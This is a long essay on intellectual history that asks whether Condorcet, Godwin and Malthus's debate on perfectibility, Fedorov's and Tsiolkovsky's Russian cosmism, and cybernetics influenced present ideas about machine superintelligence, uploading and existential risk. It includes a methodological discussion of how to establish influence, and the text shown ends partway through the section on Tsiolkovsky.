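# Russian cosmism, Enlightenment perfectibility and cybernetics as sources of ideas about machine superintelligence

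## What is being traced, and what counts as influence

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect machines to overtake humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Some also expect such machines to end ageing, run human minds as software, or kill everyone. Versions of these hopes and fears are older than the computer. In the 1790s, writers in France and Britain argued that human improvement has no fixed limit. A librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow wanted science to raise the dead, and in the 1940s a group of mathematicians and engineers developed a common theory of control for animals and machines. Historians, critics and some AI researchers have since connected all three to present ideas about machine superintelligence. The evidence for these connections ranges from a citation or a letter to merely a likeness that somebody noticed a century later.

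The best-known Russian case shows the difficulty of tracing influence. As a teenager, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky read in the Moscow library where Nikolai Fedorov worked as a librarian. Tsiolkovsky became a provincial schoolteacher and in 1903 published the first sound mathematical case for reaching space by rocket. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here*, biographers hold that Fedorov's ideas awakened his interest in outer space. Engelsberg Ideas' *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky* says instead that Fedorov heightened an obsession. For *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, Siddiqi (2016) went back to the handwritten originals of Tsiolkovsky's papers and found that they support neither version.

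The popular accounts also make different claims. Saying that Fedorov awakened Tsiolkovsky's interest is a stronger claim than saying he heightened it. Siddiqi himself, quoted by Atlas Obscura, makes a weaker claim than either, that Fedorov's ideas were "in some ways deeply embedded" in Tsiolkovsky's technical writings. That could be true even if Tsiolkovsky got the ideas from somebody else.

### The terms

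A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A machine that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else.

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. A technician might scan a preserved brain cell by cell and then simulate all its connections. On the most hopeful view, the person who died would wake up in the simulation.

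An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is one example. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might also count, even if it killed no one. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind, for instance by taking a drug that would let them live in good health to 200. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing AI systems from doing serious harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. One example is checking whether a model behaves differently when nothing in its instructions suggests it is being tested.

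Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up technological change. Its Silicon Valley form since 2022 is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and a follower would typically oppose a law requiring companies to get a licence before training a large model. One person can hold several of these positions. A transhumanist may work in AI safety or campaign against it, so evidence of where transhumanism came from does not necessarily show where either camp came from.

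### The three older sources

Perfectibility is the Enlightenment thesis that human knowledge, morals and bodies can improve without a fixed limit. William Godwin published *Political Justice* in London in 1793, and the Marquis de Condorcet wrote his *Sketch* of the progress of the human mind in Paris in 1793 and 1794. Thomas Malthus published his reply to both men in London in 1798.

Since about 1970, writers have used the name "Russian cosmism" for Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and other Russian thinkers who wanted humanity to defeat death and govern nature and space. Fedorov never used the name, and Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, calls it a typical "invention of a tradition". Fedorov (1829–1903) worked in Moscow. Two disciples published the first volume of his writings in 1906, and a second followed in 1913. Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) taught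 in two towns south-west of Moscow, Borovsk from 1880 and Kaluga from 1892.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in a 1948 book. Its early researchers met at the Macy conferences in New York, from 1946 to 1953, and at the Ratio Club in London, from 1949. The history relevant to this report runs to the mid-1960s.

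### Four kinds of link

Two thinkers' ideas may resemble each other for at least four reasons. The later thinker may have learned from the earlier one, both may have drawn on an older source, each may have reached the idea independently, or the later one may have discovered the earlier one afterwards and claimed him as a predecessor. The resemblance alone does not show which of these happened. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner (1969) described a mistake historians make when an argument in one book reminds them of an argument in an older one. They suppose that the later writer meant to refer to the earlier argument, and they begin to speak of influence.

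Documented influence requires a record of contact with the ideas, which can be a citation, a note of reading, correspondence, or membership of the same group. The contact must also have come before the later thinker held the idea in question. Tsiolkovsky's influence on the Soviet rocket engineer Valentin Glushko is documented in this way. In the autumn of 1923, aged fifteen, Glushko wrote to Tsiolkovsky to ask for copies of his works, and the two corresponded for several years. Glushko went on to design the engines that put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. He later wrote, as Smithsonian magazine reports, that Tsiolkovsky's works had shown him that the central problem was to find the best source of chemical energy and control it inside the engine. This evidence does not make Tsiolkovsky the only influence, since Glushko also recalled, according to Siddiqi, that a popular book by Iakov Perelman had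 sent him "in the correct direction".

Meetings are weaker evidence of influence than people tend to assume. Soviet writers claimed that the young Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, travelled to Kaluga to see Tsiolkovsky. Korolev apparently encouraged the story, but modern researchers doubt it. Even if the two never met, Tsiolkovsky influenced him: Korolev's copies of Tsiolkovsky's books are covered in pencil notes, and in his own 1934 book he credited Tsiolkovsky with founding the theory of rocket flight. Two people may also meet and exchange nothing of substance.

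Skinner set three conditions for claiming that one writer influenced another: the later writer knew the earlier writer's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have reached it alone. He argued that the supposed influence of Hobbes on Locke, and of Bolingbroke on Burke, does not meet these conditions, but admitted that the last one would be very hard to meet. The Finnish historian Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, went further and argued that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove.

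Applied strictly, these arguments would rule out Glushko as well, because he could in principle have worked out the importance of chemical energy by himself. That seems too strict. A more usable rule keeps the first condition in full and treats the other two as matters of degree. Two people can both hope to live longer without any connection between them, but if they share an odd, detailed scheme for doing it, there probably is one.

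Two people who never read each other can produce closely similar work because both drew on the same earlier source. To establish this, a historian has to show that both had access to the source and that the features they share are also found in it. The standard example in rocketry is Jules Verne's novels. Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1911 that Verne had planted the first seeds of the idea in his mind, and the German rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth also read Verne as a boy. Someone who compared the two men without knowing about Verne might well conclude that one had copied the other.

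Christianity, with its hopes of bodily resurrection and of a last age in which history ends, is the obvious candidate source of ideas about superintelligence and uploading. Hagemeister points to a 2004 dissertation by Ryan McMillen that traces the dream of space colonies back to Isaac Newton's day and finds its roots in the "rapture", the belief that the chosen will rise to heaven while the Earth perishes. In McMillen's reading, the rocket fits both parts of this belief because it can carry people away from the Earth and can also destroy it. Such readings are suggestive but hard to test. Access to a rare book would be some evidence of influence, but access to Christian doctrine is very little, because almost every European writer before 1900 knew it. Better evidence would be a writer's own acknowledgement, or a borrowed detail that the technical subject would not have suggested.

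Showing that someone invented an idea independently partly means showing that they did not know of earlier work, which depends on dates and on access to that work. The inventor's own word is limited evidence, because inventors have an interest in being first. Oberth published his proposals for rocket flight into space in 1923 without knowing of Tsiolkovsky's work, and the evidence for this goes beyond his own word. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 article appeared in a failing magazine, and only a few copies reached readers before the press run was confiscated. Until the 1960s historians believed that no copy had left Russia, but then one turned up in the Library of Congress in Washington. That single copy is weak evidence that Oberth saw the article. When Tsiolkovsky learned of Oberth's work, he wrote to Oberth to assert his own priority, and Oberth later helped to make him known in the West.

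Oberth therefore appears under two headings without contradiction. He and Tsiolkovsky shared Verne's ambition to leave the Earth but did not get their method from him. Verne's travellers leave in a shell fired from an enormous cannon, and the acceleration would have killed them. A link of influence holds for one idea at a time. The claim that cosmism influenced transhumanism is too coarse to check, but a historian can confirm or refute the claim that a particular author took the plan to reconstruct the dead from a particular book.

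Later adoption is the link that people most easily mistake for influence, because it produces real citations. Showing it requires the date when someone first claimed the ancestor and proof that the movement already had its working ideas by then. It also helps to know why the claimant wanted an ancestor. Canguilhem's *A Vital Rationalist* tells how Descartes became the founder of the theory of the reflex. In 1858 A. L. Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz, credited the theory to a Czech physiologist, George Prochaska. Emil du Bois-Reymond, the professor of physiology in Berlin, was the first to bring up Descartes, replying that Descartes had described reflex movement correctly a century and a half before Prochaska.

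The attribution had little textual basis. Descartes used the phrase "reflected spirits" only once in all his work, to explain behaviour that is not strictly a reflex. According to Canguilhem, du Bois-Reymond wanted Descartes as a founder both to diminish a Czech rival and to give mechanistic physiology a famous name. Later historians repeated the attribution without asking where it came from.

Canguilhem argued that nobody should call one thinker the precursor of another without showing that both asked the same questions, for the same reasons and with the same concepts. He denied that even Aristarchus of Samos, who put the sun at the centre of the universe in antiquity, was a precursor of Copernicus, although Copernicus invoked his authority. Copernicus was building a rational system of the heavens and faulted all earlier astronomy for lacking one. Canguilhem was right to warn that citations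 can mislead, since a writer may name an earlier thinker for prestige and take nothing from him. But his standard is too strict for tracing influence, because ideas usually change as one person takes them from another. It is enough to state the idea precisely and then check whether the earlier thinker held it.

Gregor Mendel's reputation shows how one kind of link can follow another. Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported the same regularities, and each took pains to show that he had read Mendel only after finishing his own work. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, a recent history of evolutionary biology, describes their work as independent. The biographical article *Johann Gregor Mendel* says de Vries may not have been truthful about what he already knew.

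Mendel was adopted as the first geneticist only later, and not everyone agrees that he was. *We still fail to account for Mendel's observations* would sooner give the title to William Bateson, who coined the word "genetics", or to Wilhelm Johannsen, who defined the gene. But biologists who read Mendel's paper after 1900 and built on it did learn from him. By then he was an influence as well as an adopted ancestor, which is another reason why a claim about ancestry needs a date.

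### Two questions

These distinctions make it possible to ask where present-day AI researchers, safety advocates and accelerationists got their assumptions about superintelligence, uploading and existential risk. They may have taken some from the older writers, reached others independently, and drawn others from still older sources that those writers also knew.

The other question is whether the history of a belief gives anyone a reason to doubt it, or whether the case for it depends only on the evidence available now. Suppose someone expects machines to outthink humanity because a chain of readers passed that belief down from a religious hope. One could argue that the belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it, which philosophers call a debunking argument.

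## Condorcet, Godwin and Malthus on unlimited human improvement

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made "perfectibility" a philosophical term in 1755, when he used it for the capacity that separates humans from other animals. According to *Perfectibilities* (2024), he thought this capacity gave humans their extraordinary potential and was also the greatest source of their unhappiness. Condorcet used the word without Rousseau's pessimism. In his French it mostly meant getting better, and it suggested absolute perfection less than the English word does now, so Baker (2004), in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, usually translated it with words such as "betterment" or "amelioration".

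Condorcet was a mathematician and a politician of the French Revolution. In July 1793, while hiding from the Jacobin Terror, he wrote that the human race was "infinitely perfectible" and that only a global physical disaster could stop its progress. The *Editors’ Introduction* to a modern translation of his *Sketch* reproduces the statement. Condorcet died in prison the following March, and the *Sketch* was published in 1795.

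### Condorcet's tenth epoch

The *Sketch* divides history into ten epochs, the tenth of which is the future. Condorcet began *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* by defending prediction. He argued that since scientists trust the laws of nature to be constant, a philosopher may predict the course of history from the past, provided he claims no more certainty than the observations allow. He then named three hopes: equality between nations, equality within each nation, and the real improvement of human beings.

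Condorcet expected the American colonies to become independent and the trading monopolies to fall. He thought that sugar grown in Africa would end the slave trade, and that other peoples would advance faster than Europe had because they could take finished results from European books. He wrote bitterly about European treachery and contempt for other races, but he had no doubt that everyone should end up where the French and the Anglo-Americans were heading. He also thought that some nomadic and "savage" peoples might dwindle and disappear.

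Condorcet blamed inequality within a nation on differences in wealth, schooling and security. A landowner's family kept his income when he died, but a labourer's family lost everything. He proposed a common fund, run on actuarial principles, that people would pay into. It would support the old, widows and orphans and give young people some capital to start with. Schools would teach everyone enough to manage their own affairs without trusting experts blindly. He thought trying to abolish inequality completely would do more harm than good, but he wanted to end unequal rights between the sexes, which he attributed solely to the abuse of strength.

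Of Condorcet's arguments, the one about knowledge most resembles later writing on superintelligence. He considered the objection that facts pile up while the mind has a fixed capacity, so progress must eventually stop. He answered that people sort facts under more general ones and find simpler proofs and better notation, which lets the same mind take in more. A young man leaving school in Condorcet's day might know more mathematics than Newton had. Better science improves teaching and better teaching speeds up science, in a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. The gains come from better methods and from more people using them, while the human brain stays the same. At that time scarcely one talented person in fifty got the necessary education, so many more could contribute.

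Condorcet asked only afterwards whether the brain and body could improve too. He reasoned that breeders had changed domestic animals and that parents pass on their features, so perhaps they also pass on strength of intellect. He also suggested that education might alter the body in ways that children would inherit, an idea that later genetics did little to support.

Condorcet expected medicine, better food and the end of both poverty and excessive wealth to lengthen life. He said that nobody would become immortal, but he expected the span between birth and natural death to keep increasing. This "indefinite" increase could mean either that the lifespan would approach a limit without ever reaching it, or that it would eventually exceed any given number of years.

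A simple series for each shows the difference. Suppose the natural span starts at 40 years and rises with every generation. If each gain is half the one before, starting with 20 years, the span keeps rising, to 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, but never reaches 80. Now suppose the gains are 20 years divided by the number of the generation: 20, 10, 6⅔, 5, 4 and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The span passes 100 years in the eleventh generation and 200 in the 1,674th. Both series give a span of 70 years after two generations, so an observer at that point could not tell which one it was following. Condorcet thought people were in this position, with reason to expect an endless increase but no way of knowing whether the span had a limit.

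In *Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet wrote that progress would never go backwards as long as the Earth kept its place and the laws of the universe produced no general cataclysm.

Condorcet himself also raised the problem of population. Improvement would increase the population, which might one day exceed the food supply, leaving humanity to alternate between good times and misery. He replied that this day was very remote and that nobody could guess what people would know by then. If it did come, people would already have shaken off superstition about sex and would understand that they owed future children happiness rather than mere existence, so they would have fewer children.

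### Godwin and the power of mind

William Godwin went further than Condorcet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he founded philosophical anarchism and believed that the spread of knowledge would gradually make government unnecessary. He came to immortality through the problem of population growth. In 1761 Robert Wallace, a Scottish minister, had proposed that people hold property in common, but then despaired of the plan because he expected it to overpopulate the Earth.

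Godwin's main answer, in *Political Justice*, was that the difficulty was very far off. He wrote that three-quarters of the habitable globe was uncultivated, that farmers could improve the rest enormously, and that people would have "myriads of centuries" to think of a remedy. He then offered his own remedy, which he labelled conjecture.

Godwin's argument starts from the influence of thoughts on the body. People move their limbs at will. A letter can make the heart race, and extreme grief or joy can kill. Godwin found that a twenty-mile walk exhausted him if he set out half-heartedly but left him fresh if he had an absorbing purpose. So the mind already has some power over processes that nobody consciously controls. He also held that mind is essentially progressive, and concluded that this power would eventually grow beyond any bound. People would learn to govern by deliberate attention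 the bodily processes that now run by themselves, including those that cause aging. He admitted that they would have to eliminate the need for sleep before they could become immortal.

Godwin suggested that such people would lose interest in sensual pleasure. Once the Earth was full they would stop having children, and since they might also be immortal, the world would hold "a people of men, and not of children". He insisted that his case for equal property did not depend on any of this.

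Godwin took the phrase "mind will one day become omnipotent over matter" from Benjamin Franklin, but in a later edition he granted that Franklin seemed to have meant labour-saving machines. Franklin also wished that somebody could invent a way of embalming drowned people so that they could be revived later. He said he would like to be immersed in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and wake up in America a century on, but he thought science was still too near its infancy for this.

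The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie had given such hopes a better foundation in the 1740s with *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine"), which described a human being as a collection of springs that wind each other up. If he was right, anyone who understood the mechanism well enough could in principle repair or change it. Mind uploading requires a view much closer to La Mettrie's, in which the mind is part of the machinery, than to Godwin's, in which the mind commands the body.

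Belief in unlimited improvement was compatible with Christianity. In the ninth epoch of the *Sketch*, Condorcet named two dissenting ministers, Richard Price and Joseph Priestley, along with the French statesman Turgot, as the first apostles of the doctrine. Priestley, better known as a discoverer of oxygen, wrote in 1768 that growing knowledge would give people command of nature and probably longer lives, and that the world's end would be "glorious and paradisiacal". He denied that humans have an immaterial soul, so his hope of life after death rested on the resurrection of the body. Price disagreed about the soul, but in 1787 he preached on the evidence for a future period of improvement, which he tied to biblical prophecy.

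Condorcet's acknowledgement is good evidence that he knew religious versions of the doctrine, but it does not make his own version religious, since he argued from schooling, insurance and mathematical notation and had only contempt for priests. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) sided with historians who regard the belief in progress as a secular form of Christian hopes for the end of history. But he also pointed out that in the usual Christian account little would change until Christ returned, while Enlightenment writers expected steady improvement.

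### Malthus's reply

Thomas Malthus's reply grew out of a conversation with his father, an admirer of Rousseau, about an essay by Godwin. *An Essay on the Principle of Population* assumes that people need food and that sexual desire will stay about as strong as it is. Malthus took unchecked population to double every twenty-five years, as in the United States, although he knew of a report, cited by Price, that settlers in the American back country doubled their numbers in fifteen. He allowed Britain's food supply to grow every twenty-five years by as much as the country then produced in total, which he thought far too generous. Starting from seven million people, he got these figures.

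| Years from the start | Population (millions) | People the food can support (millions) | Left without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

For the whole Earth, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10 after 225 years and 4,096 to 13 after 300. Malthus let food production grow past any quantity one could name, as in Condorcet's stricter sense of "indefinite", and population still outran it, so his argument does not depend on the Earth being finite. He knew that the surplus millions could never exist, and he argued that misery and vice must keep population down to the food supply.

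Condorcet and Godwin had both thought population would outgrow the food supply only in the distant future. Malthus thought this problem had existed throughout history, and he tested Godwin's ideal society by imagining it established in Britain, with no war, equal shares for everyone and benevolence as the ruling motive. Since no parent would worry about supporting a child, nearly every woman would have a family by the age of 23. Within fifty years, food for 21 million people would have to feed 28 million. People would hide corn, then steal it, and eventually call a convention and bring back private property and marriage. He reckoned that if the population doubled every fifteen years, the system would last less than thirty years.

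Malthus also argued that Condorcet, in predicting ever longer lives, had treated progress with an undefined limit as if it were unlimited. This objection does not depend on his ratios of population and food growth. He gave the example of Leicestershire sheep, which breeders wanted to have small heads and small legs. The breeders had a maxim that one could breed to any degree of nicety. If that were literally true, they could go on until the heads and legs vanished. Malthus could not say where the shrinking would stop, but he was sure that the heads and legs would never be as small as a rat's. In the same way, he said, no gardener would ever grow a carnation as large as a cabbage.

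Malthus's criticism is slightly unfair to Condorcet, who had said that nobody knew whether the human lifespan had a limit. But Malthus also denied that there was any past increase to extrapolate from. He thought climate, diet and habits made the average life longer or shorter, but he saw no sign in all of recorded history that the natural span had grown.

Malthus found a similar mistake in Godwin, who had argued from a small effect of mind on body to an unlimited one. If Godwin's eager walker were really as fresh after twenty miles as when he set out, he could walk another twenty, and then another, until the distance depended on muscle rather than mind. Malthus had toothache as he wrote this, and the excitement of writing sometimes made him forget the pain for a moment, but he did not suppose that its cause had gone away. He added that longer lives would make overcrowding worse. The problem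 would be even greater under Fedorov's plan, which also included resurrecting the dead.

Godwin took more than twenty years to answer Malthus at book length, in *Of Population* (1820). The book discusses cases of depopulation such as Hispaniola, where the native population fell from three million to 14,000 before it vanished. Such cases prove that populations can shrink, which Malthus had never denied, since he counted disease and slaughter among the checks on population growth.

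Later events undermined Malthus's argument from the two ratios, but more on population than on food, where people usually locate the error. By his rule, the world's food production in 2023 should have been at most ten times its 1798 level. Population grew about eightfold in that time, from roughly one billion to eight billion, and people on average eat better, so food production has risen by close to his maximum or more. Unchecked doubling would have produced 512 billion people. Instead, birth rates fell in one country after another as people grew richer and gained access to contraception, without famine forcing them down. Condorcet had expected something very like this. Malthus took him to be recommending promiscuity or something equally unnatural, and objected that it would destroy virtue, not that it would fail to limit births.

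Malthus's objection about the sheep has held up better. Life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since 1800, and the historian of science Lorraine Daston counts Condorcet's prediction of a doubling among his "dazzlingly prescient" ideas. But much of the increase came from fewer people dying young. The longest well-documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. The span of a life free of disease and accident, which Condorcet expected to keep growing, has changed far less than the average. This does not prove that a fixed maximum exists, and Malthus did not claim to know one. He showed only that past gains cannot by themselves establish that gains will continue without bound, and the same applies to growth equations for machine intelligence.

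Malthus's argument does not answer someone who proposes to replace the materials of the human body, and he came close to pointing this out himself. He admitted that a carnation could not grow to the size of a cabbage only because its stalk was too weak, and that other substances would bear the weight. He likewise inferred human mortality from experience of "those materials" that make up the body.

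### Transhumanists and their Enlightenment ancestors

Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, called Condorcet "our proto-transhumanist Enlightenment hero". Many other transhumanists have also claimed the Enlightenment as a source. Greg Burch told a 2001 conference of the Extropians, an American transhumanist group, that they were ready to continue the Enlightenment's programme. Max More, the group's leading thinker, had made "Perpetual Progress" the first of its principles in 1998. Academic writers also trace transhumanism to the Enlightenment. *Perfectibilities* calls the connection "quite evidently, a direct line", and the abstract of *The Philosophy of the Enlightenment as a Paradigm of Transhumanism* describes the influence as widely recognised.

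The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Hughes showed that many transhumanists of the 1990s shared Condorcet's expectations, but not that they had learned them from Condorcet. He himself traced the belief in inevitable progress through Comte, Marx and popular readings of Darwin, so transhumanists could have picked it up from many other sources. They seem to have claimed Condorcet as a predecessor only after they already held these views. A general debt to the Enlightenment is much more plausible, though most modern political movements could claim the same debt.

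Hughes argued in the introduction to his essays that the quarrels among transhumanists continue ones that Enlightenment thinkers never settled. One concerns reason, which cannot justify itself by reasoning alone, and another concerns who should rule. In a further part of *Problems of Transhumanism*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he observed that most Enlightenment philosophers put their hopes in modernising monarchs. If some people are more advanced in reason than others, it is tempting to let them govern. Hughes applied the point to machines in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010), warning that a belief in perfectibility can justify technocratic authoritarianism and that even libertarian transhumanists overlooked this danger in arguments for rule by benign superintelligent beings.

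The conflict he discussed most fully is between faith in progress and the scientific outlook, which offers no guarantee that humanity will even survive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that humanity's advance towards a merger with machines was unstoppable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also a transhumanist, published a catalogue in 2001 of ways human existence might end. At Bostrom's urging, the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ rewrote its declaration in 2009, removing a warning against "unnecessary prohibitions" of technology and adding that "not all change is progress".

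A critic writing for The New Atlantis doubted Hughes's intellectual history but thought the tensions were real. Both judgments seem fair. Anyone who expects a great deal from a powerful technology will eventually have to consider what it might destroy, whether or not their ideas came from eighteenth-century Paris. The dangers have also changed. Condorcet's cataclysm was natural, whereas Bostrom's catalogue includes many disasters that people might cause. Condorcet did ask whether improvement could lead to its own ruin, but he had overpopulation in mind and trusted reason to prevent it.

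## Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and the Russian cosmists to 1935

Condorcet had left cosmic disasters out of his forecast, and Malthus had argued that hunger would break up any society that abolished want. The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov wanted humanity to overcome both dangers by learning to steer the Earth before it perished and settling other worlds before food ran out on this one. Both projects served what he called the common task of bringing every dead human being back to life.

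The fullest account is Fedorov's own *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), a manuscript he wrote between the 1870s and the 1890s and never published. He framed it as an address from the unlearned to the learned, both believers and unbelievers. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) connects it with the great droughts and famines of those decades. Fedorov complained that science had gone from serving theology to serving trade just when people most needed it against hunger and disease.

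### The case for raising the dead

Fedorov regarded poverty, which most radicals of his day wanted to abolish, as a symptom of mortality. In passages that Chepurin and Dubilet quote, he argued that people would stay poor for as long as they died. A revolution that made all the living equal would, in his view, leave in place a deeper inequality between the living and the dead.

Fedorov then denied that anyone knew death to be unavoidable. He wrote that mortality is only an inductive conclusion, drawn from the great many people who have died so far. He proposed to call a death real only after every means of restoring life that exists in nature, including those not yet discovered, had been tried and had failed. Electric shocks had already revived a few people thought to be dead.

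Malthus had concluded from the long record of human deaths that people should expect no change. Fedorov was right that an unbroken run of deaths cannot prove the next one necessary. But no death could ever meet his standard for being real, because an undiscovered remedy might always remain, so no failure could count against his project of resurrection. Fedorov saw this as a point in the project's favour and remarked that pessimists could not prove resurrection impossible.

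The moral part of Fedorov's argument is that children owe a debt to the parents who gave them life and then died. He thought the expression "sons of dead fathers" ought to horrify anyone who heard it. In his view, the debt grows with every generation, and neither remembering the dead nor building a better world on top of them settles it, which is why he called progress "true hell". He wrote almost always of sons and fathers. According to Mikhail Epstein, in Filosofia's *Cosmism* (2021), he blamed a "feminized" industry of luxury and seduction for distracting men from their duty.

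Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who wanted people to raise the dead themselves rather than wait for a miracle. Russian has two words, *voskresenie* and *voskreshenie*, that English usually translates as "resurrection". Medzibrodszky translates them as passive and active resurrection, and Fedorov meant the active kind. His model, as Dobieszewski explains, was the raising of Lazarus, whom someone else brought back, since humans could not imitate Christ's own rising. Fedorov held that God acts through people as well as for them, and that God had left nature blind so that humans could give it a purpose.

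The work would begin with controlling the weather. Vasily Karazin, a Russian inventor of the early nineteenth century, had wanted to do this with atmospheric electricity, and Fedorov took the idea much further. He imagined people winding telegraph wires around the globe in a spiral to turn the Earth into an electromagnet. They might then gather the small iron meteorites near its orbit into rings or arches, use these to regulate the Sun's radiation, and eventually control the magnetism of the Sun itself. He offered this only as an illustration and said he was not hinting at the actual method.

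Fedorov also compared the Earth to a ship. He wrote that people should be its crew, and that they would not know for certain what force drove it until they could steer it. He believed that the Earth would eventually perish, and he asked why nature should have produced a creature who knew this but did nothing. In his metaphor, the mechanic had appeared just as the mechanism began to break down. Anyone who now thinks that foreseeing human extinction creates a duty to prevent it would agree with much of this. But Fedorov also thought that letting humanity die out would be a crime against ancestors as well as contemporaries, because the dead would lose their only chance of returning to life.

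To rebuild a dead person, the living would need the original material and some knowledge of how it had fitted together. Fedorov argued that decay is a natural process and that scattered particles cannot leave finite space, so people could in principle find them, on Earth or beyond it. To gain the knowledge, he proposed that every parish become a research society, where priests and doctors would supervise people as they studied their own senses, temperaments and inherited traits. He thought that people inherit far more than they acquire in life, so each living person carries a record of the dead. Once researchers knew the laws of heredity, they could work backwards from descendants to ancestors. He also wanted villagers to move the dead from outlying cemeteries to the centre of each settlement and study them there.

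Fedorov answered sceptical materialists with their own doctrine. If the organism is a machine that produces consciousness as the liver produces bile, he argued, then they should reassemble the machine, and consciousness would return.

Later genetics supports only a little of this plan. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Two children together carry on average 75 per cent of a parent's genes, and three carry 87.5 per cent, but none of them inherits the parent's memories. The search for particles is also difficult because the same atom may have belonged to several people in turn, and Fedorov needed all of them alive at once. In 1917 the theologian Sergius Bulgakov argued that even if the sons made an exact and conscious duplicate of a father, it would be a second copy of the same model and not the father himself. Critics now raise the same objection to proposals for mind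 uploading.

### Room for the risen

Fedorov saw that resurrecting the dead would greatly worsen the population problem Malthus had described. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born, which means roughly fourteen dead for every person now alive. Fedorov wrote that renouncing space would mean giving up on solving the economic question that Malthus had posed, and on the moral existence of humanity in general. One planet could not hold all the generations at once, so the planets and stars would become the "future abodes of the fathers".

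This passage is firm evidence that the dispute of the 1790s reached at least one Russian cosmist. Fedorov knew Malthus's problem, though he may not have read the *Essay*, since educated Europeans commonly discussed its argument by then. His solution was that people would gain territory in space and, once they had conquered death, stop having children. The end of births matters more, because new territory alone would not have satisfied Malthus. Without births, the demand for room would be very large but fixed. Godwin had also imagined a world of immortal adults who had no children, but the resemblance is too general to show that Fedorov took the idea from him.

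One of Fedorov's practical proposals was for every rural district to own a research balloon, at no more cost than people already spent on balloon shows. He thought the sight of it overhead would inspire courage and invention and prompt everyone to look for a way into space. He also thought exploration could replace war. He argued that some people in every community crave danger and will turn to fighting and revolution unless they find a great enough outlet. In his view, the huge Russian plain had bred such people, and he expected them to seek "new lands" in the sky as Siberian Cossacks had once sought them on Earth.

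### A task that nobody could refuse

Fedorov imposed the common task as a duty on every human being, living or resurrected, and Siddiqi finds that one can therefore interpret it as "distinctly totalitarian". Because the task needed everyone, no one could choose another purpose. Fedorov hoped that Russia and England would lead and that other peoples would join them willingly, "or at first even unwillingly". In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he wrote that he believed "literally" that if humanity did not unite, God would raise the dead without human help, save only the elect and condemn the rest to eternal punishment.

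The political theorist Sergei Prozorov presents Fedorov as partly a precursor of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet dispute this reading, pointing out that Fedorov thought no society could call itself adult while it still needed surveillance, coercion and punishment. He wanted to replace the state with what he called psychocracy, a society held together by inner feeling rather than external law. He also claimed that union "does not absorb but exalts each individual" (translation excerpted in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*).

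Fedorov's dislike of force seems sincere, but "totalitarian" is still a fair description of his plan. Under psychocracy, systematic study of each person's character would determine what that person needed, what work he could do and what he owed to the task. The aim was that nobody's soul should be hidden from anyone else. Such a society might manage without police, but only because it had abolished privacy. Fedorov did not say what would happen to someone who understood the task but did not want to take part, or ask whether all the dead would wish to return. The comparison with Stalinism is about resemblance, not influence, since very few Soviet leaders are likely to have seen his book.

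### Tsiolkovsky's living atoms

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the mathematics of space travel in 1903, but he began to print his philosophical reasons for it only in 1914, with the booklet *Nirvana*. In *Цели звездоплавания* ("The Aims of Star Travel") (1929), he observed that people at home and abroad were writing a great deal about whether such travel was possible, then asked what sense it would make. He published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime, mostly at his own expense. They can be deliberately vague. In the foreword to *Будущее Земли и человечества* ("The Future of the Earth and Humanity") (1928), he explained that he was only sketching a vast picture and that details would tire the reader.

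Tsiolkovsky set out his views most fully in *Monism of the Universe* (1925), which Siddiqi summarises. He held that all matter consists of one substance and obeys one set of laws (monism), and that all matter is alive and can feel (panpsychism). The living units were "atoms of ether", which were indestructible and smaller than ordinary atoms. In his view, a human being is a temporary association of these atoms. When it breaks up, the atoms survive and sooner or later become part of other living things.

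Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1928 that "death is one of the illusions of a weak human mind." He reasoned that an atom in a rock has no memory or sense of time, so millions of years pass as if they had not happened, and the atom experiences its successive lives as a single one. He was sure that this life would be blissful. Siddiqi thinks these beliefs largely explain why Tsiolkovsky showed surprisingly little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide.

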